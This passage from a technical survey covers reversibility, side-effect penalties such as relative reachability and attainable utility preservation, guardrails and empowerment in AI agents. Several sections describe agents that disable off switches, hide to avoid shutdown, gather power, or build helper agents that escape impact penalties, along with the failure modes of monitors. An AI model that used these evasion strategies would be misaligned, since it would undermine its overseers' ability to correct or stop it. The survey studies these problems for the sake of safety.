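The work on viability described so far treated failure as permanent. Martin (2004), in *The Cost of Restoration as a Way of Defining Resilience*, considers systems that may recover from failure at a cost. Her example is a lake surrounded by farms. Phosphorus from fertiliser washes into the water, and above a certain concentration the lake turns murky. The permitted region K contains the states in which the water is clear and the farms are profitable, and its viability kernel contains the states from which good management can maintain both conditions.

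Outside the kernel, Martin assigns each state y a cost c(y), the lowest cost of any course of management that restores clear water and profitable farming before a deadline. The cost is 0 if they need never be lost and infinite if nothing restores them in time. Resilience is the inverse of this cost in the worst case. If D(x) is the set of states that a disturbance could push the system into from x, then

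resilience(x) = the minimum of 1/c(y) over all y in D(x),

with 1/0 counted as infinity. If the cost is years of murky water, a lake that would need at best 4 years to recover from the worst expected spill has a resilience of 1/4.

The phosphorus concentration P changes at the rate

L − bP + rP^q / (m^q + P^q),

where L is the yearly input from farming and b is the proportion that the lake loses. The last term is phosphorus that the sediment releases back into the water. It rises steeply around P = m and levels off at r. Managers can change L only gradually, and the farms become unprofitable if L falls below a minimum.

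Martin compares lakes that differ in b, with r = m = 1 and q = 8. When b = 0.8, a murky lake recovers once inputs have fallen far enough, and every simulated course that started inside K but outside the kernel eventually returned to the kernel. When b = 0.4, the lake can stay murky even with no farming, because at a concentration of about 2.5 the sediment releases phosphorus as fast as the lake loses it. Most courses that started inside K but outside the kernel then ended in permanently murky water, so their cost was infinite and their resilience zero. All these starting points had clear water and profitable farms but were outside the kernel, so Λ would be 0 for every one of them, while the cost of return distinguishes temporary losses from permanent ones.

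If the farmers can't accept any loss, the best policy is to cut inputs to the profitable minimum as fast as possible and hold them there. If their losses are weighed against other costs, it is better to cut below the minimum for a while, clear the lake sooner, and then let inputs rise again. The more weight Martin gives to the ecological cost, the deeper the temporary cut. She leaves out what the managing institution spends on changing the inputs because she considers it external to the system.

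Her model also leaves out the slow build-up of phosphorus in mud and soil. A follow-up, *Lake eutrophication*, adds phosphorus in the sediment as a third variable and allows for uncertain parameters.

### Learning whether an action can be undone

Basin stability and Martin's resilience both require a model that can simulate the return. Reinforcement learning researchers have tried to estimate reversibility from experience instead. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes one such method, Reversibility-Aware Exploration, which takes pairs of states that occur near each other in the agent's history and trains a classifier to predict whether a move from one to the other is more likely than the reverse. Breaking a vase gets a low reversibility score without anyone labeling it, because vases in the history go from whole to broken and never back. The paper's own method, PAINT, trains a classifier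 to detect when the agent is already in an irreversible state, so that the agent can ask for help.

The order of events in the data reflects the agent's habits as well as the physics. If researchers always carry a robot back to its charger, the data contain no trips in that direction, and a classifier may label an easy return as impossible. *Learning to Undo* (2025) identifies two other problems. The fixed time window misses returns that take many steps, and a single threshold for blocking actions works poorly when mistakes are easier to reverse in some parts of an environment than in others. The paper replaces the classifier with a running estimate over an adjustable number of steps and connects it to a mechanism that rolls the agent back after a bad move.

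Pandya, Bland and colleagues, in *From Refusal to Recovery*, apply the idea of a recovery policy to agents built on language models. A *guardrail* is software that checks a model's outputs before they take effect, and most guardrails only block the outputs they classify as unsafe. But if the model is steering a car towards an obstacle, blocking its output doesn't stop the car. Their guardrail, ReGuard, learns both to detect danger and to choose a safer action. "Recovery" here means getting back to a course that avoids failure, not necessarily to an earlier state.

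ReGuard is a small language model with one billion parameters, trained on the consequences of actions in a simulator. It learns a score Q for each action a, given its internal representation z of the text describing the situation:

Q(z, a) = (1 − γ)·ℓ(s′) + γ·min{ ℓ(s′), max over a′ of Q(z′, a′) }.

The margin ℓ(s′) is the distance to failure in the next state, and is negative once failure has occurred. The minimum takes the smaller of this margin and the best the agent can do afterwards, so an action that looks safe now but makes a collision unavoidable gets a low score. When a proposed action's score drops too low, ReGuard replaces that action with the highest-scoring one.

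In the driving test, the guardrail received only text descriptions of the obstacles and chose how to steer at each step. It reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A comparison system with direct access to the car's true position succeeded in 85.2%. GPT-5, which has since been superseded, succeeded in 39.5% with minimal reasoning and no special training.

ReGuard's weak point was predicting when its own recovery policy would fail. It correctly identified 99% of the cases where the policy could keep the car safe after a proposed action, but only 56% of the cases where the policy would fail. It therefore tended to overestimate its ability to recover, which is more dangerous than underestimating it.

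The researchers also tried adding a separately trained recovery policy to a conventional monitor. This hardly improved the success rate, even though the recovery policy performed well when it drove the whole way. The monitor had learned to predict only whether the next action would cause a collision, so it raised the alarm too late to steer away. The result supports training detection and recovery together, because the right moment to intervene depends on what the recovery policy can still do.

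There is less evidence from shopping. An agent had a limited number of moves to bring a cart under a $50 budget before checkout. ReGuard succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o with no extra training, while the untrained Llama models succeeded from four or five. In a third test, the guardrail could only advise a simulated driver, and the researchers told it the correct move. Its advice cut failures from 54.7% to 25.4% with an ordinary driver, but only from 67.8% to 57.1% with one who responded only to urgent warnings. When an agent needs someone else's cooperation to recover, a count of its own options overstates its control over the recovery. All three tests relied on simulators that reliably detect failures, and many real tasks have no such simulator.

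For agents that use software tools, another approach is to work out how to recover from an action before taking it. *POLAR* (2026) derives a sequence of recovery steps from a formal description of the tools and presents it so that a person can inspect it before deciding whether to approve the action.

### What a successful return leaves out

An agent may be able to undo an action, but only at too high a cost. In *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) give each action a cost and ask whether the agent can undo an action within a budget k. An action is *weakly* reversible within k if, after every possible outcome, there is some way back that costs at most k when things go well. It is *strongly* reversible within k if the agent has a policy that gets it back for at most k however things turn out.

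In the paper's example, returning an item costs a shopping agent 10 and every other action costs 1. Adding an item to the cart is strongly reversible within 1, because one action undoes either outcome. To undo an order that has already shipped, the agent must return the item, search again, and put it back in the cart, which costs at least 12 in total. But the item may become unavailable just as the agent tries to add it, which forces another search. The agent will eventually succeed if it keeps trying, so a yes-or-no test classes the order as reversible, even though the worst-case cost of undoing it has no upper limit.

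The worst-case cost can also be misleadingly high. If each attempt to add the item worked half the time, the average cost after shipping would be 10 for the return plus 4 for the searches and attempts, or 14. Canonaco and colleagues don't calculate averages, because their models contain no probabilities. They suggest that an agent should ask a human before taking any action without an acceptable strong budget.

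Some losses remain even after a perfect reversal. *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that an agent can't recover the time and computing it has used, and leaves them out of the agent's state because they don't affect what it can roll back. Leaving them out is reasonable for planning a rollback but less so for assessing harm, since a patient whose treatment an agent cancels and then reinstates has still lost the weeks in between.

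The agent's return may also do nothing for other people, or may harm them. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: somebody must have a full record of the earlier state, the person or system responsible must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A leaked document fails the last condition even if the agent deletes every copy it can find.

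They drafted reversibility ratings for 536 tools that AI agents can use and put 115 of them in the highest class, which covers disclosures and other actions that may be impossible to undo. These ratings involve considerable judgement. One author, relying mostly on suggestions from an AI system, reviewed 148 of the tools, agreed with the draft on 75 and gave 67 a higher rating. The differences came partly from assumptions about who could carry out the recovery and whether outsiders might have seen the change.

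Their experiments with files and databases show that restoring an earlier state exactly can itself cause damage. Suppose an agent edits a shared file, a colleague adds a paragraph, and the agent then restores its saved copy. The colleague's paragraph is lost. Merging the two versions preserved the later work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but when they overlapped, the procedure left the conflict for someone else to resolve. Similarly, if an agent creates a database table and a colleague adds a row, deleting the table returns the database to its exact earlier state but destroys the row.

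## Penalties for closing off or opening up possibilities

A reward function usually describes a task and gives no value to anything else, so the box-carrying robot described earlier may break a vase in its path. Alignment researchers call this the side-effects problem. Krakovna and colleagues relate it to the frame problem, an old puzzle in AI about how to specify everything an action leaves unchanged. A designer would need an equally long list to specify everything a robot should leave alone.

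Rewarding the agent for being able to return to its starting state avoids the list, but this stops working when the task itself requires something irreversible. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) point out in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* that the agent then loses the same reward whether it breaks an egg or sets the kitchen on fire. A better penalty would compare everything the agent can still do with everything it could have done otherwise. This requires choosing a baseline and a deviation measure, and each choice can introduce different problems.

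### Compared with what?

The obvious baseline is the *starting state*, which works as long as only the agent causes change. Krakovna and colleagues give a counterexample in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry restaurant customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, every state that contains it is out of reach, and the agent incurs a penalty for a change it didn't cause. The agent can avoid the penalty by taking the sushi off the belt, a behaviour they call *interference*.

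The *inaction* baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the beginning. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to step in. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. In the inaction world the vase is broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent is penalized for it at every step. The agent therefore does best by rescuing the vase, collecting the reward, and then putting the vase back on the belt, which is called *offsetting*.

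The *stepwise inaction* baseline, which comes from the work on attainable utility preservation (AUP), is what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase is therefore penalized for the rescue only once, when it earns the reward. After that, the baseline includes the intact vase, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back where it would break.

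This baseline can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it hits the ground, it would break even if the agent did nothing, so the agent is never penalized. The usual remedy is an *inaction rollout*, in which the agent simulates doing nothing from both the actual state and the baseline state and compares the two futures. If its model can predict the fall, the vase breaks only in the future simulated from the actual state, and the agent is penalized when it lets go.

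### Putting a number on the difference

The simplest deviation measure is *unreachability*, 1 − R(s; s′), where s is the actual state, s′ is the baseline state, and R is the reachability score defined earlier. It hits its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent can't get back to the baseline state, and further damage adds nothing. Relative reachability instead averages the loss over every state x in the environment:

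d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max( R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0 ),

where |S| is the number of states. Each state adds to the penalty if it has become harder to reach than it would have been from the baseline. States that have become easier to reach add nothing.

This example ignores distance and everything in a room except three vases. Each vase is either whole or broken, so there are eight states, and the agent can reach all of them while the vases are whole. If it breaks one vase, it can no longer reach four of the eight states, so the penalty is 4/8 = 0.5. The penalty is 0.75 for two broken vases and 0.875 for three. The unreachability penalty would be 1 in all three cases.

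The penalty grows with the damage, but more and more slowly. In a room with a hundred vases, breaking the first still adds 0.5, and after ten the penalty has already reached 0.999, so breaking the other ninety adds almost nothing. This happens because the formula counts every combination of whole and broken vases as a separate state of equal importance. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback, since people care about reaching some states much more than others.

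AUP replaces the states with a set of auxiliary reward functions. For each of them, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the expected return under reward function i if the agent takes action a and then does whatever is best for that reward function. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, Turner and colleagues define

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

AUP reward = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s).

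Here R is the task reward and λ is the weight on the penalty (not the safety floor λ from earlier). The penalty is divided by the scale because the auxiliary rewards come in arbitrary units. If the agent could earn 6 on one auxiliary goal and 4 on another after doing nothing, and an action changes these to 3 and 5, the penalty is 3 + 1 = 4 and the scale is 10. With λ = 0.67, the action reduces the agent's reward by about 0.27. If a designer set one auxiliary goal for each of the hundred vases, the penalty for breaking each vase would be at least as large as for the first.

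An absolute difference penalizes the agent for the gain from 4 to 5, even though a more capable agent is usually more useful. Turner and colleagues give the example of an agent that predicts its designers are about to switch it off. Once off, it can't pursue any goal, so all its auxiliary values would drop to zero, while hiding in the factory keeps them high. If only losses are penalized, hiding carries no penalty, because it is a gain compared with shutdown. An absolute difference penalizes hiding heavily and more generally discourages the agent from gathering power, which is the concern behind the POWER measure. Krakovna and colleagues note that it also makes it harder for the agent to bring about changes people want.

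Both measures turn out to be cases of a single formula, which they call a value-difference measure:

d(s; s′) = Σₓ wₓ · f( Vₓ(s′) − Vₓ(s) ).

| | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|
| What x ranges over | every state | the auxiliary reward functions |
| Value Vₓ | reachability of x | best return under x |
| Weight wₓ | 1/\|S\| | 1/Scale, or 1/number of functions |
| f(d) | max(d, 0), losses only | \|d\|, gains and losses |

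The choice of what to measure is independent of the choice of which changes to penalize. A designer could penalize gains in reachability, or penalize only losses in auxiliary value. If each auxiliary reward function gives a reward of 1 for entering a particular state, and the agent can collect it only once, the two measures have the same values.

### Why reachability should matter at all

Both penalties began as reasonable guesses that worked on small examples. The 2020 paper tries to derive one from a simpler assumption, which is that people will probably want the agent to do something else afterwards in the same environment. An agent that has smashed the vase can't later put flowers in it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add a reward for being able to complete a future task that nobody has chosen yet:

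r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σᵢ F(i) · Vᵢ(s).

F(i) is the probability of future task i. In the paper, each task is to reach one particular state, and every state is equally likely to be the goal, so Vᵢ(s) is the familiar reachability score. D(s) is 1 if the current task ends in s and 1 − γ otherwise, because the paper treats the discount factor γ as the probability that the current task continues.

They also define exactly when an agent has an incentive to interfere. It has one if some policy would earn more than the baseline policy when the task reward is removed and only the auxiliary reward is left.

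The formula above fails this test. Suppose an environment has two states, x₀ and x₁, and can move from x₀ to x₁ but not back. By default it moves to x₁, but the agent can hold it in x₀. Holding it there keeps both states available for future tasks, so the agent does better by holding it unless a task at x₁ is at least 1/(1 − γ) times as likely as a task at x₀. For γ = 0.99, this threshold is 100. The sushi problem has the same structure, with the uneaten sushi as x₀.

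The repair adds an imaginary second agent, which follows the baseline policy from the start. The real agent gets credit for a future task only once both of them have reached the goal. When outcomes are certain, the credit for task i is the smaller of Vᵢ(s) and Vᵢ(s′), so being more capable than the imaginary agent earns nothing. The credit the agent misses out on is

Vᵢ(s′) − min( Vᵢ(s), Vᵢ(s′) ) = max( Vᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s), 0 ),

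which is the term inside relative reachability. The two methods therefore create the same incentives in deterministic environments, and the paper proves that in these environments the agent has no incentive to interfere. As the description in *Be Considerate* (2021) makes clear, the reward depends on the agent's *own* ability to complete the tasks. Other people's plans get protection only where they need the same things.

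### Tests on small grids

Turner and colleagues tested agents in five grids, each with one possible side effect. Depending on the grid, the agent can wedge a crate in a corner, bump into a person, disable an off switch, rescue a vase and then put it back on the belt, or block a pallet moving towards somebody. The agent earned 1 for completing the task, and the researchers subtracted 2 for the side effect in a score hidden from the agent. The full AUP agent used 30 random auxiliary reward functions and λ = 0.67, and it planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model. The other versions of AUP in the table each change one thing.

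| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Full AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, no model | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
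| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

The failures match the theory's predictions. Relative reachability used the inaction baseline and penalized only losses, and it failed the two tests in which those choices cause problems. Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass all five with the other baseline and an absolute difference, which penalizes gains as well as losses. The table is good evidence about baselines and about penalizing gains, but it doesn't establish that measuring random goals is better than measuring states.

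The version without a model failed because it looked only one step ahead. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, worth 1 per step, and γ = 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 250, and doing nothing now and disabling it next step is worth 249. The penalty is therefore only 1. The real alternative to disabling the switch is shutdown, and comparing against that would give a penalty of 250.

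Krakovna and colleagues ran every combination of baseline and deviation measure on their own grids and got similar results. With the starting-state baseline, agents using relative reachability or AUP took the sushi. Unreachability failed to stop the agent from pushing a box into a corner with any baseline. With the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losses disabled an off switch, while those penalized for the absolute difference left it alone. Relative reachability with no discounting was an exception to the offsetting problem. It passed the vase test even with the inaction baseline, because taking a vase off a belt is reversible and so incurs no penalty for the agent to offset.

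In the future-tasks experiments, an agent rewarded for being able to return to the start avoided the side effect only where the task required nothing irreversible. The future-task agent avoided the side effects with or without a baseline, but it left the sushi alone only with one, and took it in every episode otherwise. Exact computation ran out of memory on the largest grid, a box-pushing puzzle with three boxes, so the researchers used a neural network that estimates the value of any goal from any state. The agent then caused about one side effect per episode instead of three.

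All of these grids are tiny, and the researchers designed each one to expose a fault they already had in mind.

### SafeLife

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) ran the first large test in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. They used SafeLife, a collection of randomly generated game levels based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. These levels have billions of states, compared with dozens in the earlier grids. The agent earns rewards for building grey patterns or removing red ones. Like the vases, green patterns don't count towards the task reward, and the agent can destroy one just by walking too close. The side-effect score measures how much the arrangement of green cells at the end of an episode differs from what it would have been without the agent.

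In the small grids, each auxiliary reward function assigned a random number to every state, but such a function would be far too hard to learn here. Instead, the agent moved at random for 100,000 steps, and the researchers trained a network to compress what it saw into a single number. That number became the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning to maximise it, then 3.9 million steps on the actual task, while λ rose slowly from 0.001 to 0.1. The researchers compared this agent with one trained on the task reward alone using PPO, a standard learning algorithm.

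| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's | AUP's task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns, new cells appearing at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove patterns | about 75% | similar |

A cruder penalty on every changed cell caused fewer side effects than AUP on the second and fourth tasks, but earned less reward. On the third task, where cells change by themselves, it usually earned no reward. This is a fair argument for measuring abilities instead of counting changes, at least in environments that change by themselves.

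Surprisingly, one auxiliary reward was enough. The researchers' explanation is that optimal values rise and fall together across most reward functions. If so, an agent's ability to achieve almost any one goal indicates its ability to achieve the others. But four or eight auxiliary rewards did worse than one, the reverse of the result on the small grids, and the researchers had no settled explanation for the
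 difference. The "random" reward was also not fully random, because a network had extracted it from the agent's own observations. When they replaced it with a truly random projection of the screen, the penalty roughly halved side effects on the third task and did little on the others. The size of the benefit also varied between sets of runs. In a later set on the first task, the same settings produced just over half of PPO's side effects and 98% of its reward.

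### A penalty inside a larger design

Other proposals have since used AUP as a component. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses it in a design for *corrigible* agents, which let people correct them or shut them down. The agent has five separate utilities, ranked in this order: deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, having a low impact, and doing the task. A version of AUP serves as the low-impact utility.

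The agent in this setting can't see the whole state, so it has a belief b about what the state might be. After an action the belief becomes b′, and the penalty is the average change in k auxiliary utilities:

(1/k) · Σᵢ | E_b[uᵢ] − E_b′[uᵢ] |.

One of the utilities might be 1 if the off switch works and 0 if it doesn't. The formula looks like AUP, but it compares the expected level of each utility, while AUP compares the best level the agent could attain. A lost option therefore counts only if one of the utilities measures it, as the switch utility does.

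Nayebi spaces the ranked weights so widely that no amount of task reward can make up for a violation higher in the order. This removes the risk that the agent will do a large amount of damage for a large reward. It also brings back the omelette problem, because the agent can't make the omelette if breaking eggs noticeably changes one of the auxiliary utilities.

Nayebi proves that the design is corrigible in a single round of interaction. For many rounds, he proves an upper limit on the probability that the agent acts without approval, lies, or takes an irreversible step, even if it has learned its utilities imperfectly. This second result requires each safety margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of all the weights. But the margin for low impact can't be larger than the low-impact weight, which is the smallest of the four safety weights. γ must therefore be below 1/9, so a reward two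 steps away counts for at most about 1% of its value, and the theorem doesn't cover agents that plan ahead to any useful degree. Nayebi also writes that AUP signals computed from a language model's internal representations work for chats of about 4,000 tokens, but that agents working for hours with tools will need richer training data.

### No baseline is right everywhere

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) traces the open problems with these penalties to basic design decisions. Choosing the baseline may be the hardest of these decisions, and Krakovna and colleagues changed which baseline they recommended between their two papers.

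Krakovna and colleagues favoured stepwise inaction in their earlier paper, but their later paper gives an example where it fails. An agent has to leave a house to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. An inaction rollout penalises the agent for the vase when it opens the door, which it has to do in any case. Once the door is open, the vase would break by default, so the agent gains nothing by closing it. A baseline that runs from the beginning still contains the intact vase, which gives the agent a reason to go back and shut the door. Krakovna and colleagues therefore now recommend running the baseline from the start.

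But closing the door is also offsetting, since the agent undoes an effect of its own action. The baseline that makes the agent shut the door also makes it put the rescued vase back on the belt. Naiff and Goel conclude that some offsetting is desirable in the short term and dangerous in the long term, because other people may have made decisions that rely on the change. They suggest a compromise in which the agent plans over a limited window and compares its plan with inaction from the start of that window. This seems sensible to me, but somebody still has to choose the length of the window.

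"Doing nothing" can also be a bad default. A self-driving car on a winding road will crash if it does nothing, so the stepwise baseline doesn't penalize it for spilling coffee on the seats, or for ruining anything else that the crash would have ruined anyway. "Keep following the road" would be a better baseline, but it is specific to driving, and these penalties were meant to avoid having to specify something new for each task. The future-tasks paper takes the baseline policy as given and leaves the choice to later work.

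### How heavy the penalty should be

If the penalty weight λ is too low, the agent causes damage, and if it is too high, the agent does nothing. In Turner and colleagues' grids, the upper limit is 1. Reaching the goal ends the episode and reduces every auxiliary value to zero, so the penalty equals the scale it is divided by and the agent earns 1 − λ. If λ is above 1, that reward is negative and the agent never finishes. In SafeLife, a final λ of 0.5 made the agent more cautious than the usual 0.1, and at higher values it stopped moving.

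Finding a good weight β is easier in an experiment than in practice. In their earlier paper, Krakovna and colleagues picked the β that scored best on a hidden measure that included safety. They could do this because they knew what the right behaviour was. Their 2020 rule is more realistic because it takes the largest β at which the agent still completes its task, which anyone can check without knowing the side effects.

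Naiff and Goel describe a similar procedure, in which the operators start with a weight so high that the agent does nothing and lower it until the agent becomes useful. They point out that this assumes there is a range of weights where the agent is both safe and useful, and that behaviour changes smoothly enough for the operators to find it. The agent might go straight from useless to harmful. It might also foresee a long-term effect that its operators don't, and they would then pass the safe range without noticing.

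The same difficulty affects penalties unrelated to AUP. *RLVP* (2026) describes an "inaction trap", in which a policy trained mainly on a penalty learns to avoid the penalty by doing nothing useful. It recommends keeping the task reward as the main signal and penalising only specific bad actions that a program can check for, such as running a destructive command. This is good advice where it applies, but it requires a list of bad actions, which impact penalties were supposed to make unnecessary.

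### The helper that the penalty does not see

Stuart Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) works out in detail the loophole mentioned earlier, in which an agent builds a helper that the penalty doesn't cover.

In his example, a robot earns its reward when any robot presses a blue button. Under the inaction baseline, it incurs a penalty whenever it could get a red button pressed sooner than it could have at the start, when it was eight moves away. The short route to the blue button passes close to the red one, so the robot has to take a detour of 28 moves to avoid the penalty. But the parts for a second robot are lying next to it, and this helper could walk the short route in nine moves. As long as the helper ignores orders, its position doesn't affect how quickly the *first* robot could get the red button pressed. The first robot avoids the penalty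 by staying where it is, and it gets its reward sooner than it would by taking the detour if it can build the helper in fewer than 19 moves.

The first robot escapes the penalty only if the helper does not obey it. If the helper were obedient, the first robot could shout "go south" as the helper passed the red button, and this would count as one of the first robot's own abilities. The first robot therefore avoids the penalty by giving up control, which is hardly an improvement in safety.

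The stepwise baseline is easier to evade because it never penalizes an agent for doing nothing, so only building the helper could trigger a penalty. Armstrong's agent avoids that penalty by programming the helper to stand still for two turns and then act freely. During construction, the agent's fastest way to the red button is still to walk there, so its measured ability doesn't change. Once the helper is running, the agent does nothing from then on. Inaction rollouts restrict the helper a little, because it must then preserve the agent's measured ability, but it can otherwise act freely.

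Penalties on losses are much harder to evade. Suppose the only legs available are the agent's own. If it gives them to an independent helper, it can no longer reach the red button and is penalized for the loss. It can still build a helper that obeys it. *Subagents and impact measures*, Armstrong's summary of his results, gives the general rule that helpers let an agent become stronger than the penalty would permit, but not weaker.

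Penalizing an agent for gaining abilities as well as losing them gives it a reason to build a helper. Naiff and Goel don't consider this a reason to prefer relative reachability, which penalizes only losses. A very powerful agent has so many ways to reach any given state that it can make drastic changes and still keep every ability it had. Penalizing only losses therefore leaves it free to gather power and disable its off switch.

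One objection is that a large set of auxiliary goals would put many conditions on the helper at once, and satisfying them all might be impossible. Armstrong accepts that the conditions multiply, but answers that a capable agent would have many more ways to satisfy them than his toy robot. He adds that the helper need not bring the penalty down to zero, only below what the agent would incur by doing the job itself.

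Another fix could be to use the agent's own task as the auxiliary goal. A helper that kept the measured ability low would then also hold back the task. But doing nothing would still incur no penalty under the stepwise baseline, and the penalty would no longer protect vases or anything else unrelated to the task.

A more thorough change is to measure the world instead of the agent. Naiff and Goel describe a proposal known as "twenty billion questions", which tracks a huge number of facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, and penalises the agent if these facts differ from the baseline. The measure counts a change no matter who caused it. However, people have to choose facts that harmless actions don't affect.

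Nayebi requires any agent that the first one creates to inherit the same five utilities. If the rule holds, this helper has the same restrictions as its maker, but somebody has to decide what counts as a helper. Armstrong notes that a boulder rolling in the right direction could do the job in his grid, and a boulder has no utilities to inherit. The agent may not even need a helper. If it can block its own ability to turn while walking, it can go straight down the short corridor past the red button without a penalty, because it can no longer turn aside and press it.

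## Agents rewarded for keeping their own options open

AUP gives an agent a reason not to gain abilities. Other researchers have done the opposite, rewarding agents for having as many options as possible, often with no other goal. In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) motivate this by observing that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open, just as they would rather be free than imprisoned. They propose that being prepared is a good stand-in for evolutionary fitness, which no animal can calculate.

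### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. They treat the link from an agent's actions to what it later senses as a communication channel, like a noisy telephone line. The agent puts an action in at one end and its sensors pick up the result at the other. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, the most information that could get through it:

E(s) = max over p(a) of [ H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s) ].

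A is an action or a sequence of n actions, S′ is what the agent senses afterwards, and p(a) is any way of choosing among the actions. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty about an outcome in bits. The first term measures how varied the outcomes are, and the second measures the variety that remains once the action is known, which is due to chance. Because the formula takes the maximum over p(a), it measures what the agent could do, regardless of what it actually does.

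When every action has a certain outcome, the second term is zero and empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct outcomes. For the boat above the waterfall, counting "over the edge" as one final state, the outcomes are:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viable actions (Λ) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Outcomes after 1 step | 2 (1 bit) | 2 (1 bit) | 2 (1 bit) | 1 (0 bits) |
| After 2 steps | 3 (1.58 bits) | 4 (2 bits) | 1 (0 bits) | 1 (0 bits) |
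| After 3 steps | 5 (2.32 bits) | 4 (2 bits) | 1 (0 bits) | 1 (0 bits) |
| After 4 steps | 5 (2.32 bits) | 5 (2.32 bits) | 1 (0 bits) | 1 (0 bits) |

Over two steps, B scores higher than A because going over the waterfall counts as an outcome like any other. A crew that always moved to the neighbouring place with the highest two-step empowerment would shuttle between A and B forever. It would never go over the waterfall, but it would spend half its time at B, one wrong stroke from C, where the fall is already certain.

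The crew avoids C because a wrecked boat has only one possible future. Salge and colleagues equate zero empowerment with death and note that an agent maximising empowerment therefore has a built-in drive to stay alive. Nobody has to define a failure set to produce this drive, but it only helps the agent avoid failures that would leave it with few possible outcomes.

Randomness lowers empowerment even when every outcome remains reachable. Suppose an agent has two buttons, each meant to light a different lamp. If the buttons always work, the agent's empowerment is 1 bit. If each button lights the wrong lamp one time in ten, empowerment drops to 0.53 bits. If each lights the wrong lamp half the time, empowerment is zero, although the agent can still end up with either lamp lit.

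The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm is the usual way to find the maximum when there is noise. It starts by giving every action sequence the same probability, measures how much each one's results differ from the average, makes the more distinctive sequences more likely, and repeats until the estimate settles. This becomes difficult for longer sequences because there are so many of them. Five actions give 3,125 sequences over five steps and nearly 10 million over ten. One shortcut is to keep only the sequences that add most to the total and extend those. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) also lists approximations that learn without a model of the environment.

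In the first demonstration, an agent in a 10 by 10 maze could step in four directions or stay put. Over five steps, its empowerment ranged from 3.46 bits, or 11 reachable squares, to 5.52 bits, or about 46. Squares with high empowerment tended to be close, on average, to the rest of the maze, so a local calculation gave information about the whole maze. This can't always hold, because anything beyond the five-step horizon has no effect on empowerment.

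An agent's empowerment depends on what it can sense as well as what it can do. In one experiment, an agent moved around an open grid containing a movable box. When the agent could sense only its own position, its empowerment was the same everywhere. When it could also sense the box, its empowerment was higher near the box, because paths that ended on the same square could leave the box in different places. The agent's actions had the same effects as before, but it could now detect more of them. When the box was fixed in place, it only blocked the agent's movement, so empowerment was lower near it.

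More power and better senses don't always make the measure more useful. An agent that can reach every square from every other has the same empowerment everywhere, so the measure gives it no reason to prefer one place to another. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". The same thing happens on a small scale in the boat example at four steps, when A and B tie.

When actions are continuous, such as motor torques, empowerment is infinite unless the researcher assumes some noise, because a perfectly precise number can carry unlimited information. A common method treats the world near the current state as linear, with Gaussian noise and a limit on the strength of the actions. This splits the problem into separate channels of known capacity. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses this method and includes a "sensor" that selects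 which parts of the future state count toward empowerment, so a designer can change which options the agent values just by changing the sensor.

Most of these calculations also assume that the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) instead lets each action depend on everything observed so far. This feedback can raise empowerment when outcomes are uncertain.

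### Causal entropic forces

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, proposed a physical version of the idea. They consider all the paths a system might take over the next τ seconds from its present state x, and define the entropy of those paths as

S(x) = −k · Σ Pr(path | x) ln Pr(path | x),

where k is Boltzmann's constant. (The original has an integral in place of the sum.) A force then pushes the system in the direction in which this entropy increases fastest:

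F(x) = T · ∇S(x).

The "temperature" T sets how hard it pushes.

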